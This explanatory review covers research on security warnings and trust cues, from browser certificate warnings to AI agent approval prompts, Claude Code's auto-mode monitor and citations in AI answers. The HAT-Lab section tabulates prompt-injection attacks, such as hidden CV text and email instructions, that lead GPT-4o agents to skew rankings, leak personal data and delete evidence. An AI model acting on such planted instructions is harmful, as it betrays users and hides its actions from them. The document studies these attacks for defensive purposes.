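Most people continued past the warning in all three browsers, so the survey answers did not predict behaviour well. People were only 5 to 10 points more cautious with their bank than with a library catalogue, although they had far more to lose. Firefox 3, which did best, made people go through several steps to continue, and some found this so complicated that they asked to use a different browser. Outside the laboratory, someone who switched browsers would count as having heeded Firefox's warning.

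Results like these persuaded many security researchers that people ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this in *Alice in Warningland*, using Firefox and Chrome records of how people responded to 25.4 million warnings during ordinary browsing. The warnings appeared mostly in May and June 2013, to users who had agreed to share such data.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
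|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings of every type except Chrome's certificate warning. Browser makers had redesigned their warnings since the earlier studies, which probably explains part of the improvement. The laboratory setting also made people less careful in the earlier studies. When another team repeated Sunshine's experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Schechter's bank customers had been more careful with their own accounts than with invented ones.

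People also heeded the more accurate warnings more often. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list of dangerous sites that is hardly ever wrong. Certificate warnings are much less reliable. Akhawe and Felt cite an earlier finding that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning. Users may have learned from experience which warnings to believe, although the warnings also looked different and described different dangers.

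Trust in a site can make people less likely to believe a warning about it. The share of Chrome's malware warnings that people clicked through varied between 11% and 25% from week to week. Chrome showed this warning even when a well-known site had accidentally loaded an advert from a dangerous domain. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may not have believed the warning in such cases because they trusted the site. People who trust chatgpt.com could likewise disbelieve a warning on a malicious chat there.

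Chrome's 70% isn't directly comparable with Firefox's rate, because Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site but clicks through to another on nine visits. Firefox records one click-through in two warnings, or 50%, while Chrome records nine in ten, or 90%. Chrome also blocked some important sites completely when their certificates failed, which removed warnings that people would have been especially likely to heed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could account for up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers. A click-through rate therefore depends on when and how often the browser shows a warning that users can bypass, as well as on how carefully they respond.

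### A safe default

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested whether images, extra steps and styling made Firefox's warning more effective than Chrome's. They attributed between a third and a half of the difference to design.

*Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes how Google then rewrote Chrome's warning to help people understand the danger or, failing that, to keep them safe. The team replaced a technical paragraph about certificates with one sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

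The new text did little to improve understanding. A survey asked people whether ignoring the warning while checking their email might give their computer malware or let a hacker read their messages. With the new text, 49% correctly chose the hacker, up from 38% with Chrome's old text but no better than guessing between the two answers. When asked what a hacker could see if they ignored a warning on Bank of America's site, only 18% chose bank statements, the same share as with the old text. Most thought the hacker could see everything on the list, including documents on their own computer.

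The new design had a much larger effect on behaviour. The team tested the versions on users of pre-release Chrome for a month, with 4,000 to 4,700 warnings per version. People turned back from 30.9% of the old warnings. Putting the new text in the old design raised this to 32.1%, and adding the new design raised it to 58.3%. When Google released the new warning to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

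A cue can work through its default option even when people don't understand it. Chrome users responded to half of certificate warnings within about two seconds, which leaves little time to think about network attacks. The new design made the button for going back the most obvious one, whereas the old design had made continuing look as normal as leaving. When someone opens a link from a summarised page, an AI assistant could similarly show the real destination and make the button back to the conversation the most prominent. Many people would probably go back even if they had never heard of prompt injection.

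But a default also turns people away from genuine sites. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings involved real attacks, so they showed that people became more cautious, but not whether they became better at spotting danger. If a warning turns back 60% of visitors whether or not the site is dangerous, only the software that decides when to show it is telling dangerous sites from safe ones. The team also couldn't count the people who failed to find the link or switched browsers, though it saw no complaints about this in Chrome's help centre.

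### How repetition weakens a warning

Even a well-designed warning can lose its effect through *habituation*, a weakening response to a signal that people see repeatedly. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), explain it with a theory from neurobiology:

1. When someone first sees a warning, their brain forms a mental model of it.
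2. The next time, the brain automatically compares the warning with the model. If they match, the person pays less attention.
3. Each repetition strengthens the model, so attention falls further.
4. During a break, the model fades and some attention returns.
5. If the warning looks different, it no longer matches the model, and attention recovers.

The same research group had already tested part of this in a single session. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans in one experiment and mouse movements in another, and found that people got used to a warning more slowly if its appearance kept changing.

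Vance and colleagues extended the test to a working week. They scanned the brains of 15 people at the same time each day for five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Participants saw 20 security warnings that always looked the same, each four times a day. Another 20 varied by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by jiggling or zooming as they appeared. Brain activity and eye movements dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and continued to fall during the week. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The changing warnings held attention better on all five days.

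Vance and colleagues conclude that habituation is an automatic biological response, not wilful carelessness. If so, telling users to pay more attention is unlikely to help much. But the participants viewed dozens of warnings a day in a scanner and had nothing to decide, whereas most Chrome users see no more than one certificate warning a month.

A later experiment, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), recorded people's real decisions over three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the private data each app requested. People heeded the warnings much less as the weeks passed. The decline was slower among those whose warnings changed appearance, and they were still heeding most warnings at the end.

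If an AI assistant changes a warning's appearance every time, users could find fake warnings harder to spot because they wouldn't know exactly what a real one looks like. An attacker's imitation would only have to look like another variation. The app would need to keep at least one feature constant, such as the warning's place in a reserved display area.

Habituation to frequent notifications may also carry over to rare security warnings, an effect that Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues examine in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*. Something similar appears to have happened when Egelman's participants mistook a phishing warning for a routine message about certificates. If an assistant announced new features in the same box as its security alerts, users might mistake an alert for a routine announcement.

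### Making people look at the key fact

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) tested whether people still read a message they have seen many times. Participants clicked through the same message box repeatedly and quickly, and then its contents changed. Only 14% noticed immediately, according to Vance and colleagues. In a follow-up experiment, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds.

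Bravo-Lillo's team also studied ways to force attention to the key fact in a message, such as small obstacles users must deal with before installing software. Felt and colleagues report that these obstacles led participants to make better decisions about what to install. In an older experiment, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón used a simpler obstacle, a security warning that shuffled the positions of its buttons so that people could not click from memory. Participants ignored this warning less often in risky situations.

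An extra click is less useful if it gives people nothing new to consider. Akhawe and Felt found that 85% of the people who opened Firefox's final confirmation box for a certificate went on to confirm. They suspect that people decide once, when they see a warning, and that further clicks rarely change that decision.

An obstacle should therefore make the user check the fact that matters, such as the site's address. Before opening a link from a summarised page, an assistant could ask the user to pick the address from a list of three. Someone who expected openai.com would have to notice that it wasn't listed. Users would tolerate this once a month but not on every link, so the app would need a reliable way to choose which links to ask about.

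### When almost every alert is false

Hostile content is probably rare in ordinary use, which makes it hard to build alerts that people can believe. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers and 100 of them contain hostile text. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other answers would produce 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

| Invented example | Hostile answers | Harmless answers | Total |
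|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alert | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the detector's 10,094 alerts (0.94%) are true, even though the detector sounds accurate. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would see an alert about every five days, but a true one only about every 17 months, after roughly 105 false ones.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more hostile text. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 instead of one in 100, it would raise about 100 false alerts, and nearly half of all its alerts would be true. If it caught all 100 hostile answers but still flagged one harmless answer in 100, only 1% of its alerts would be true.

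Whether people should check such alerts depends on how much time and effort it takes to find out whether the content is sound. If each check took a minute, users would spend about 106 minutes for every hostile answer they found. Even if that was worthwhile overall, each user would see that most of their checks found nothing hostile.

*Warning fatigue* is the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing many that were irrelevant or false. It differs from habituation, which can happen even if every warning is true. Changing a warning's appearance may restore attention, but it won't make people believe a warning that is wrong 99% of the time.

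Akhawe and Felt found signs of warning fatigue in Chrome. The most common certificate error, an unrecognised issuer, made up 56% of certificate warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates. They were also faster to dismiss it, with about half of the click-throughs coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Something other than fatigue may explain these differences. A site with an unrecognised issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so its regular users expect it, while an expired certificate is more of a surprise.

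### Approval prompts in AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, often ask for permission before they act. These prompts are active warnings, and they may be the last chance to stop an action caused by text planted in a web page or file. They also appear far more often than browser warnings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked before running most commands or changing files, and a developer could see dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day.

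Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a figure of 93% and attributed "approval fatigue" to frequent prompts.

People with a high approval rate may still be paying attention, because most requests may be harmless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a careful developer might refuse those 10, plus 20 harmless ones they had no use for, and approve 97%. A developer who refused 30 at random would also approve 97%, but would probably let all 10 dangerous requests through.

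Anthropic also reports that when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are clearly willing to refuse when they see a reason to. But developers can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and a routine command gives them less to disagree with. The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands people miss.

Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a programming task in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

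This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of all prompts, and testers late in a session refused dangerous commands almost as rarely. The two figures come from different people doing different work, but if they are roughly comparable, the prompts by then hardly helped testers distinguish dangerous commands from others.

Developers working on their own projects may be more careful than these testers, who had nothing to lose. Akhawe and Felt's field data showed how misleading results from such a setting can be. The decline during a session could have causes other than fatigue. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. The company also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was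 promoting a replacement for manual approval.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of these users may have been working where little could go wrong. For the others, frequent prompts led to less protection than a few well-chosen ones would have given.

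The replacement, called auto mode, has a second model check each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Its published error rates show the same trade-off as the invented detector's. In an earlier version, a quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's own work. A slower second check cut this to 0.4%, but in a sample of only 52, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

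Even a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce many false alerts. If 100 actions in a million were dangerous, as in the invented example, the detector would catch about 83 and wrongly flag about 4,000. People would soon learn to dismiss these alerts if they saw them all, but they rarely see them, because when auto mode blocks an action, Claude normally looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user instead.

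Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A dangerous command can look like part of the task, so the prompt would have to show more than the command for users to catch an attack. An origin label could show that the idea for the command came from a web page Claude had just read. This would give a developer a specific reason to hesitate, especially if the app displayed the label only for the few actions where the source mattered.

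## An experiment on whether people notice a deceived AI agent

Anthropic's test of approval prompts covered only programming and one kind of warning. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of warning across a wider range of work. They built a platform, HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), where people did everyday and professional tasks with the help of an AI agent. Something had misled the agent in every task, and the researchers tested whether the user would notice.

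The 303 participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. About half used AI every day, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Each person did three of the nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. A tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the work, so that they wouldn't treat it as a security test.

| Task | What misled the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advert | A letter spells "University" as "Universität" |
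| Choose a candidate from CVs | Hidden text in one CV | That candidate ranks too high |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire | A patient who isn't severely depressed gets a dangerously high score |
| Assess a programmer's code | A planted comment in the code | The assessment is flawed |
| Answer a question by web search | A page at the top of the results | The agent stops searching and invents citations |
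| Find a software library | A false guide among the agent's reference documents | The agent recommends malicious software with a lookalike name |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | Poor separation between the two bookings | Private health details appear in the flight booking |
| Deal with emails | Instructions in an email | The agent sends out personal data and deletes the evidence |
| Compare transport options | An altered description of a booking tool | The agent adds $10 to a competitor's fare |

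The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The attacks succeeded in 98.9% of trial runs, so almost everyone worked with a misled agent. Newer models may resist such attacks more often, but the experiment was about what people notice when an attack succeeds.

### Ranking job candidates

In the hiring task, the participant played a manager who had to find the best candidate for a job. The task went roughly like this:

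1. The participant received a job description and several CVs as ordinary PDF files, and asked the agent to compare the candidates.
2. The agent read all the text in the files, including an invisible layer in one CV. The hidden text credited the candidate with a "superior education background" and with extensive experience in mathematics, which the job description treated as a priority.
3. The agent ranked this candidate higher than the visible CV justified.
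4. The participant could question the agent, open the CVs or accept the ranking.
5. A questionnaire asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual.

A careful manager who opened the CV would not have seen the hidden text, and could only have noticed that nothing on the page supported the agent's praise. The agent presented the candidate's own claims as its assessment, much as ChatGPT presented the false account notice in ChatGPhish as part of its answer.

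### Three warnings compared

Each participant saw one of three warnings, none of which was an origin label. Two were passive indicators. One of these was a disclaimer about possible risks, shown once at the start, and the other was a small icon and reminder beside every answer. The third warning was active. It was an alert that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the task until the participant acknowledged it.

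| Warning | People | Tasks where people noticed something odd | Technical professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 183 | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder | 60 | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert | 60 | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Participants only had to answer "yes" or "unsure" when asked about anything unusual or questionable to count as noticing. The researchers then asked them to describe the problem. The share who identified it correctly was 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert.

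Only 24% of the people who were shown the disclaimer remembered noticing it, so most of that group worked much as they would have without it. The alert interrupted people because of suspicious output, so it is more surprising that they later reported nothing odd in three-quarters of tasks. Some of those who did report a problem may have been recalling the alert rather than something they had spotted themselves.

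Li and colleagues describe three balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The published rates match the group sizes in the tables. With three tasks each, 183 people did 549 tasks, and 8.6% of 549 is 47. The other two rates correspond to 36 and 45 of 180 tasks, and the three counts together give the reported overall rate of 14.1%.

The rates are therefore shares of tasks, although the paper's summary presents 8.6% as a share of participants. The researchers count 85 people, or 28%, as noticing an attack, presumably because a person had to notice only one of the three attacks to be counted.

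The uneven group sizes also raise doubts about the random assignment. If each person had an equal chance of seeing each warning, a group of 183 would be almost impossible. The researchers may have recruited more people for the disclaimer at a different time. If so, the groups could differ in more than the warning they saw.

Even with equal groups, the 5-point difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance. The gap between the disclaimer and the other two is much larger. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that repeating a warning or interrupting people helps them notice a deceived agent more than a single disclaimer does, but little evidence that interrupting helps more than repeating.

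### When checking is easy

The alert's effect varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues explain the variation by *verification cost*, the time and effort a user needs to check whether content is sound. Users who doubted a search answer could look at its citations, and those who doubted a cover letter could reread it and find a German word. Users would have needed the competitor's real price to catch the inflated fare. In the email task, the agent had deleted the attacker's message and its own reply.

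*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives the reasoning behind this explanation. When a task is hard and the AI's explanation is also hard to check, people have good reason to accept the answer without checking it. If checking becomes much easier than doing the task themselves, it becomes the better choice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advisers provided by organisations, likewise finds that features that make an answer easier to check have more reliable effects than general warnings.

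When people saw only the disclaimer, they noticed few problems in any of the four tasks, even those where checking was easy. An easy check seems to have helped only when something prompted people to make it. The alert helped little when people had no practical way to follow it up.

This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on little data. About 20 people did each task with the alert, so the rates of 50% and 15% represent roughly ten people and three. The researchers also didn't measure how long a check took. The tasks differed in other ways, and the problem in the email task may have been missing evidence rather than the effort of finding it. A better test would keep the attack the same and change only how easily people could check it. In the travel task, for example, one group's alert could include a link to the competitor's own price.

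The same idea could improve the hiring task if an alert showed the agent's claim about mathematics beside the hidden line it came from. The manager could then judge the problem in seconds, whereas an alert that only flagged the ranking as suspicious would leave them to reread every CV. But the app would first have to detect the hidden text, and if it could do that reliably, removing the text might be better.

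### Warnings that made the agent seem safer

Some participants took the warnings as a reason to trust the agent. Li and colleagues found that people who missed an attack often said their trust in AI had increased, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional who missed the attack said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". This person seems to have taken the alert as evidence that the product was well protected rather than as a reason to check the answer.

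People in the alert group who missed the attack also enjoyed the session more, rating it 4.59 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed something. The researchers take the group's high ratings as a sign that people value a useful interruption, but the people the alert didn't help gave the higher average ratings.

It is harder to show that the warnings caused the extra trust. A session that seems to go well may raise trust by itself. One teacher had believed that AI output needed checking two or three times, "but this was just fine". People who miss an attack despite an alert may also be unusually trusting to begin with. Comparing the change in trust between whole groups, including people who noticed the attack, would avoid this second problem.

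Other evidence for the effect is weak. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice with and without disclaimers. The claim that disclaimers raise trust depends on comments like one respondent's that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. That question was a poor measure, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, while the highest average for any version was 3.40.

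*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) offers contrary evidence. Participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to be sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with and flatter them. Two explicit warnings about this lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the warning and the kind of trust. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference. Even the explicit warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people.

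Warnings probably reassure some users without raising trust in general. The more important finding for a company choosing a warning is that trust can fall slightly while people keep following the advice. A survey that measured only trust would make such a warning look more useful than it was.

### The comparisons HAT-Lab lacked

HAT-Lab had no group without a warning, so the disclaimer's effect is unknown. Since so few people remembered the disclaimer, 8.6% may be close to the share who would have noticed without any warning, but this is a guess.

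Nobody did the tasks without an agent either, so the experiment can't measure trust transfer. In the software task, the researchers could have had one group read the false guide directly and another get it through the agent. If more people in the second group had chosen the malicious library, that would have suggested the agent added to the guide's credibility. This comparison wouldn't work for the hiring task, because the hidden text would have no effect on a person reading the CV.

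Every task contained a problem, which is a more serious limitation for judging the warnings. Someone who answered "unsure" every time would count as having noticed all three attacks, even if they would have said the same about good work. The experiment therefore measured how suspicious people were, but not whether they could tell bad work from good.

The experiment didn't test warning fatigue. Li and colleagues report no false alarms, and participants worked for only 20 to 25 minutes. People who had spent months dismissing false alarms would probably have noticed at a lower rate than the 25% recorded here.

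However, the questionnaire may have raised the share of participants who noticed later manipulations. In the published example, from the cover-letter task, the form first asked whether anything seemed unusual, then revealed that hidden text had altered a letter and asked how serious this was. If the other forms followed the same pattern, participants knew about one manipulation before they answered questions about the next. Without that warning, the low totals might have been even lower.

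The main results also rely on self-reports. HAT-Lab recorded clicks and messages, but the published rates don't show how many managers chose the wrong candidate. A manager could have found the ranking odd and accepted it anyway, or noticed nothing and still preferred someone else.

### Checking the wrong thing

A smaller experiment measured what people did and included correct output as well as errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, wrong code that passed the automatic checks in two, and code that visibly failed the checks in the other two. The researchers had planted the errors, so the experiment involved no third-party text.

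Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but they often tested the wrong thing. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's bill and left out refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the omission. A participant had to try a charge with an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero. In five of the 71 tasks, participants produced evidence of the error but failed to recognise it.

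This qualifies the explanation based on the effort of checking. The refund test takes a few seconds, but a person has to think of refunds first. A warning that names the part to check would therefore help more than one that tells people to be careful.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that caution fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but just 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people saw the tasks in that second order, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

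The result is still relevant to training people with simulated attacks, a remedy that Li and colleagues favour. Over 90% of the participants who noticed an attack after seeing the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future, but nobody followed up to see whether they were. If one success is enough to relax people, a single training session may not protect them for long.

### Technical knowledge

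Technical professionals did no better than other people in HAT-Lab, and they noticed slightly less with all three warnings. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts focus on the quality of an agent's work and assume the agent is honest.

The evidence that expertise makes people worse at noticing a deceived agent is thin. Across all three groups, professionals noticed something in about 12% of tasks and other people in about 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. The most striking figures come from people who saw the disclaimer and had to find a software library, where none of the professionals noticed a problem, compared with 8.1% of the others. These percentages would fit groups of 22 professionals and 37 others, in which case only three people account for the difference. The researchers had also tried to give the specialist tasks to people with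 relevant backgrounds, so some of the "others" may have been experienced programmers.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programming knowledge did help people fix the hidden errors. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

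The two experiments required different kinds of knowledge. Someone who knows Python can see that a program ignores refunds, but may not recognise a malicious library with a plausible name, because that requires suspicion about where the recommendation came from.

Before the tasks in HAT-Lab, 76% of people said they often or always checked AI output, but the researchers found that they noticed no more attacks than those who said they checked less often. Confidence in spotting problems made no difference either. People who found the agent's output inconsistent with their expectations noticed far more attacks, but this is nearly circular, since finding an answer inconsistent is much the same as noticing that it seems odd.

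### Following advice they doubted

While HAT-Lab mostly shows how often people missed a problem, a small deception study shows what can happen when they suspect one. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 people, none of them security professionals, that they were testing a chatbot that gave security advice. Each had to set up a work laptop by choosing a password and configuring its firewall, antivirus software, encryption and screen lock. They used a real copy of Windows but had no internet access, so the chatbot was their only source of help.

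For the first three tasks, the chatbot gave mostly good advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give bad advice. This version recommended passwords of three or four letters, for instance, and said that modern practice no longer required long ones. The order of the topics varied, so both versions gave advice on every topic.

Lit and colleagues report that participants followed the bad advice in 16 of the 30 tasks. They also report that eight people followed all of it and four followed some, which would come to about 20 tasks, so the exact count is uncertain.

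Many of them had doubts. The researchers classed participants as trusting the good chatbot in 34 of 42 tasks and the bad one in 11 of 28. People therefore had some sense that the advice had changed, but they often followed it anyway. One participant followed the firewall instructions while having "little confidence in their correctness". Another would not trust a chatbot to help an ordinary person secure a computer, yet opened two risky connections through the firewall because the chatbot recommended it.

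Participants who didn't understand firewalls didn't know what else to do, even if they doubted the advice. Participants were more likely to resist when they had some knowledge of their own. Five of the six people whom the bad chatbot advised on screen locks distrusted it, since the risk of leaving a computer unlocked is obvious. Its advice to run several antivirus programs at once fooled more people, because extra protection sounds sensible even though the programs can interfere with each other.

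Participants also confused accurate directions with good advice. One rejected the suggestion to turn off the screen lock but trusted the chatbot slightly more afterwards, apparently because it had correctly explained where to find the setting. An attacker could exploit this by surrounding one harmful step with instructions that work. The disk-space guide on ChatGPT's site similarly had a malicious command among plausible steps.

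The setting encouraged participants to follow the chatbot's advice. The instructions told them to use it to complete each task, and they knew researchers were observing them. One participant explained, "I trust it because I was told to use it". An employee whose company provides a chatbot may feel similar pressure, but someone at home can search elsewhere or give up. The study had 15 participants and no comparison group that read the same advice in a document, so it can't show how much of the compliance was due to the chatbot.

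Lit and colleagues propose displaying advice separately from step-by-step directions, so that accurate directions don't make the advice seem more credible. They also want company chatbots to cite sources by default, such as the company's own security policy. They tested neither idea. One participant asked the chatbot several times how to make a secure password, didn't know whether to trust its suggestions, and then made a password from the names of a person and a pet. A link to the company's password rules might have helped this participant settle the doubt quickly, as long as the compromised chatbot couldn't choose where the link led.

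## Citations and confidence marks in AI answers

AI products use citations more than any other provenance cue. A citation is usually a small number or a site's name beside a sentence, linked to the claim's source. Some products also use *confidence marks*, which are colours or phrases that show the system's estimate of how likely a statement is to be true.

A citation can help readers tell sound answers from unsound ones if they open it and check whether the page supports the answer. If they only notice the citation and feel reassured, it raises the credibility of sound and unsound answers equally.

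### Links in AI search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several cues on 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The answers came from what is now Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Everyone read the same words, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six presentations. After each answer, participants rated how much they trusted it and how willing they were to share it with a friend, on seven-point scales.

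| Presentation | Trust, compared with a plain AI answer | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with confidence marks | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with other users' ratings | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI answer with an explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Li and Aral showed the "ordinary search" group the text in the design Google uses for a highlighted search result and told them that AI had not written it. This group trusted the text slightly more, but the difference may be due to chance. The main statistical test treated each person's nine ratings as independent. When Li and Aral instead shuffled people between groups at random, a gap at least this large appeared in about 27% of the shuffles. The difference in willingness to share was more robust.

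People were therefore a little more reluctant to pass on text from an AI, but there is only weak evidence that they trusted it less. The AI presentation added no credibility, which fits Huschens and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT's interface didn't raise ratings. Both versions looked like Google, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much people would have trusted the same text on an unknown site.

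Links raised trust by 0.09 points. When Li and Aral replaced one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one, they detected no difference in trust. They conclude that even wrong or invented links raise trust, but they showed only that one bad link doesn't cancel the benefit of having links. People might have reacted differently if every link had been bad.

Google's AI had made mistakes in two of the nine answers, which allows a rough check of whether links helped people tell faulty answers from correct ones. The answer about fighting inflation included measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who read that title had a reason to doubt the answer, yet links significantly raised trust in it. Links had no clear effect on trust in the other faulty answer, which gave too narrow an age range for a vaccine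 booster. They also raised trust in two of the other seven answers. This pattern doesn't suggest that links helped people recognise the mistakes.

People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each question and made roughly one extra click for every three questions. Some may have read a source carefully, but six seconds is too short for the average participant to have opened an article and found the relevant sentence.

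To mark confidence, Li and Aral coloured statements green if they had valid references and orange if other evidence online conflicted with them. They report that both high-confidence and low-confidence marks reduced trust. However, answers with only orange marks scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, almost all of the drop in trust came from the orange-only version, and people trusted answers with both colours about as much as unmarked ones.

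Lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result, since the orange statements were disputed. The marks reduced trust in the two faulty answers, but also in the answers on taxes, healthcare and climate change. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so it's unclear from the ratings whether they doubted the right sentences.

Each answer carried a line giving the share of other users who had found such information helpful. The researchers had picked this percentage at random, so it was no guide to whether an answer deserved trust. Yet answers with a low percentage scored 0.21 points lower on trust than answers with a high one, more than twice the difference that links made.

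### Relevant and random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers added zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, which the researchers found by searching Google for the answer, and others got random ones from other people's questions. The citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over a number showed the web address.

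Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but that trust was 0.27 points lower when the citations were random rather than relevant.

According to the paper's summary, random citations also raised trust. But the increase in these figures was only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance given how widely the ratings varied. The only direct comparison between random citations and no citations covered just the answers whose citations people had checked, and it showed no significant difference.

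The gap in trust between answers with relevant citations and those with random ones is also hard to explain. A citation number looks the same whatever address it links to, and people checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers. Those checks could account for the whole gap only if random citations lowered trust by nearly three points whenever someone checked them, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Much of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the people in the two groups.

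People who checked citations trusted the answers less, as Ding and colleagues had predicted from a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But participants chose whether to check, so the result doesn't show that getting more people to check would lower their trust. Someone who already doubted an answer would have been more likely to look at its source. An irrelevant web address could also have caused the doubt, or an odd answer could have led to both the check and the low rating.

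The measure of checking was also generous because it counted any mouse movement over a number. Of the people who saw five numbers, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of that difference may be accidental, because the mouse is more likely to pass over one of five numbers than over a single number.

To measure the effect of checking sources, researchers need to randomly influence who checks. Sohn, Hong and Park did something close to this in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* by adding "I'm not sure" to half of a chatbot's answers. Participants opened the source for 70% of these answers and 30% of the others. When they opened the source, they accepted 58% of answers if it was relevant and 16% if it was unrelated.

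This suggests that a few words of doubt can prompt a useful check, but the pilot had only six participants. Its results also group acceptance by whether the source was relevant, not by whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong, and a participant who rejected a correct answer because its source was unrelated would have been careful but mistaken.

### How often people open the sources

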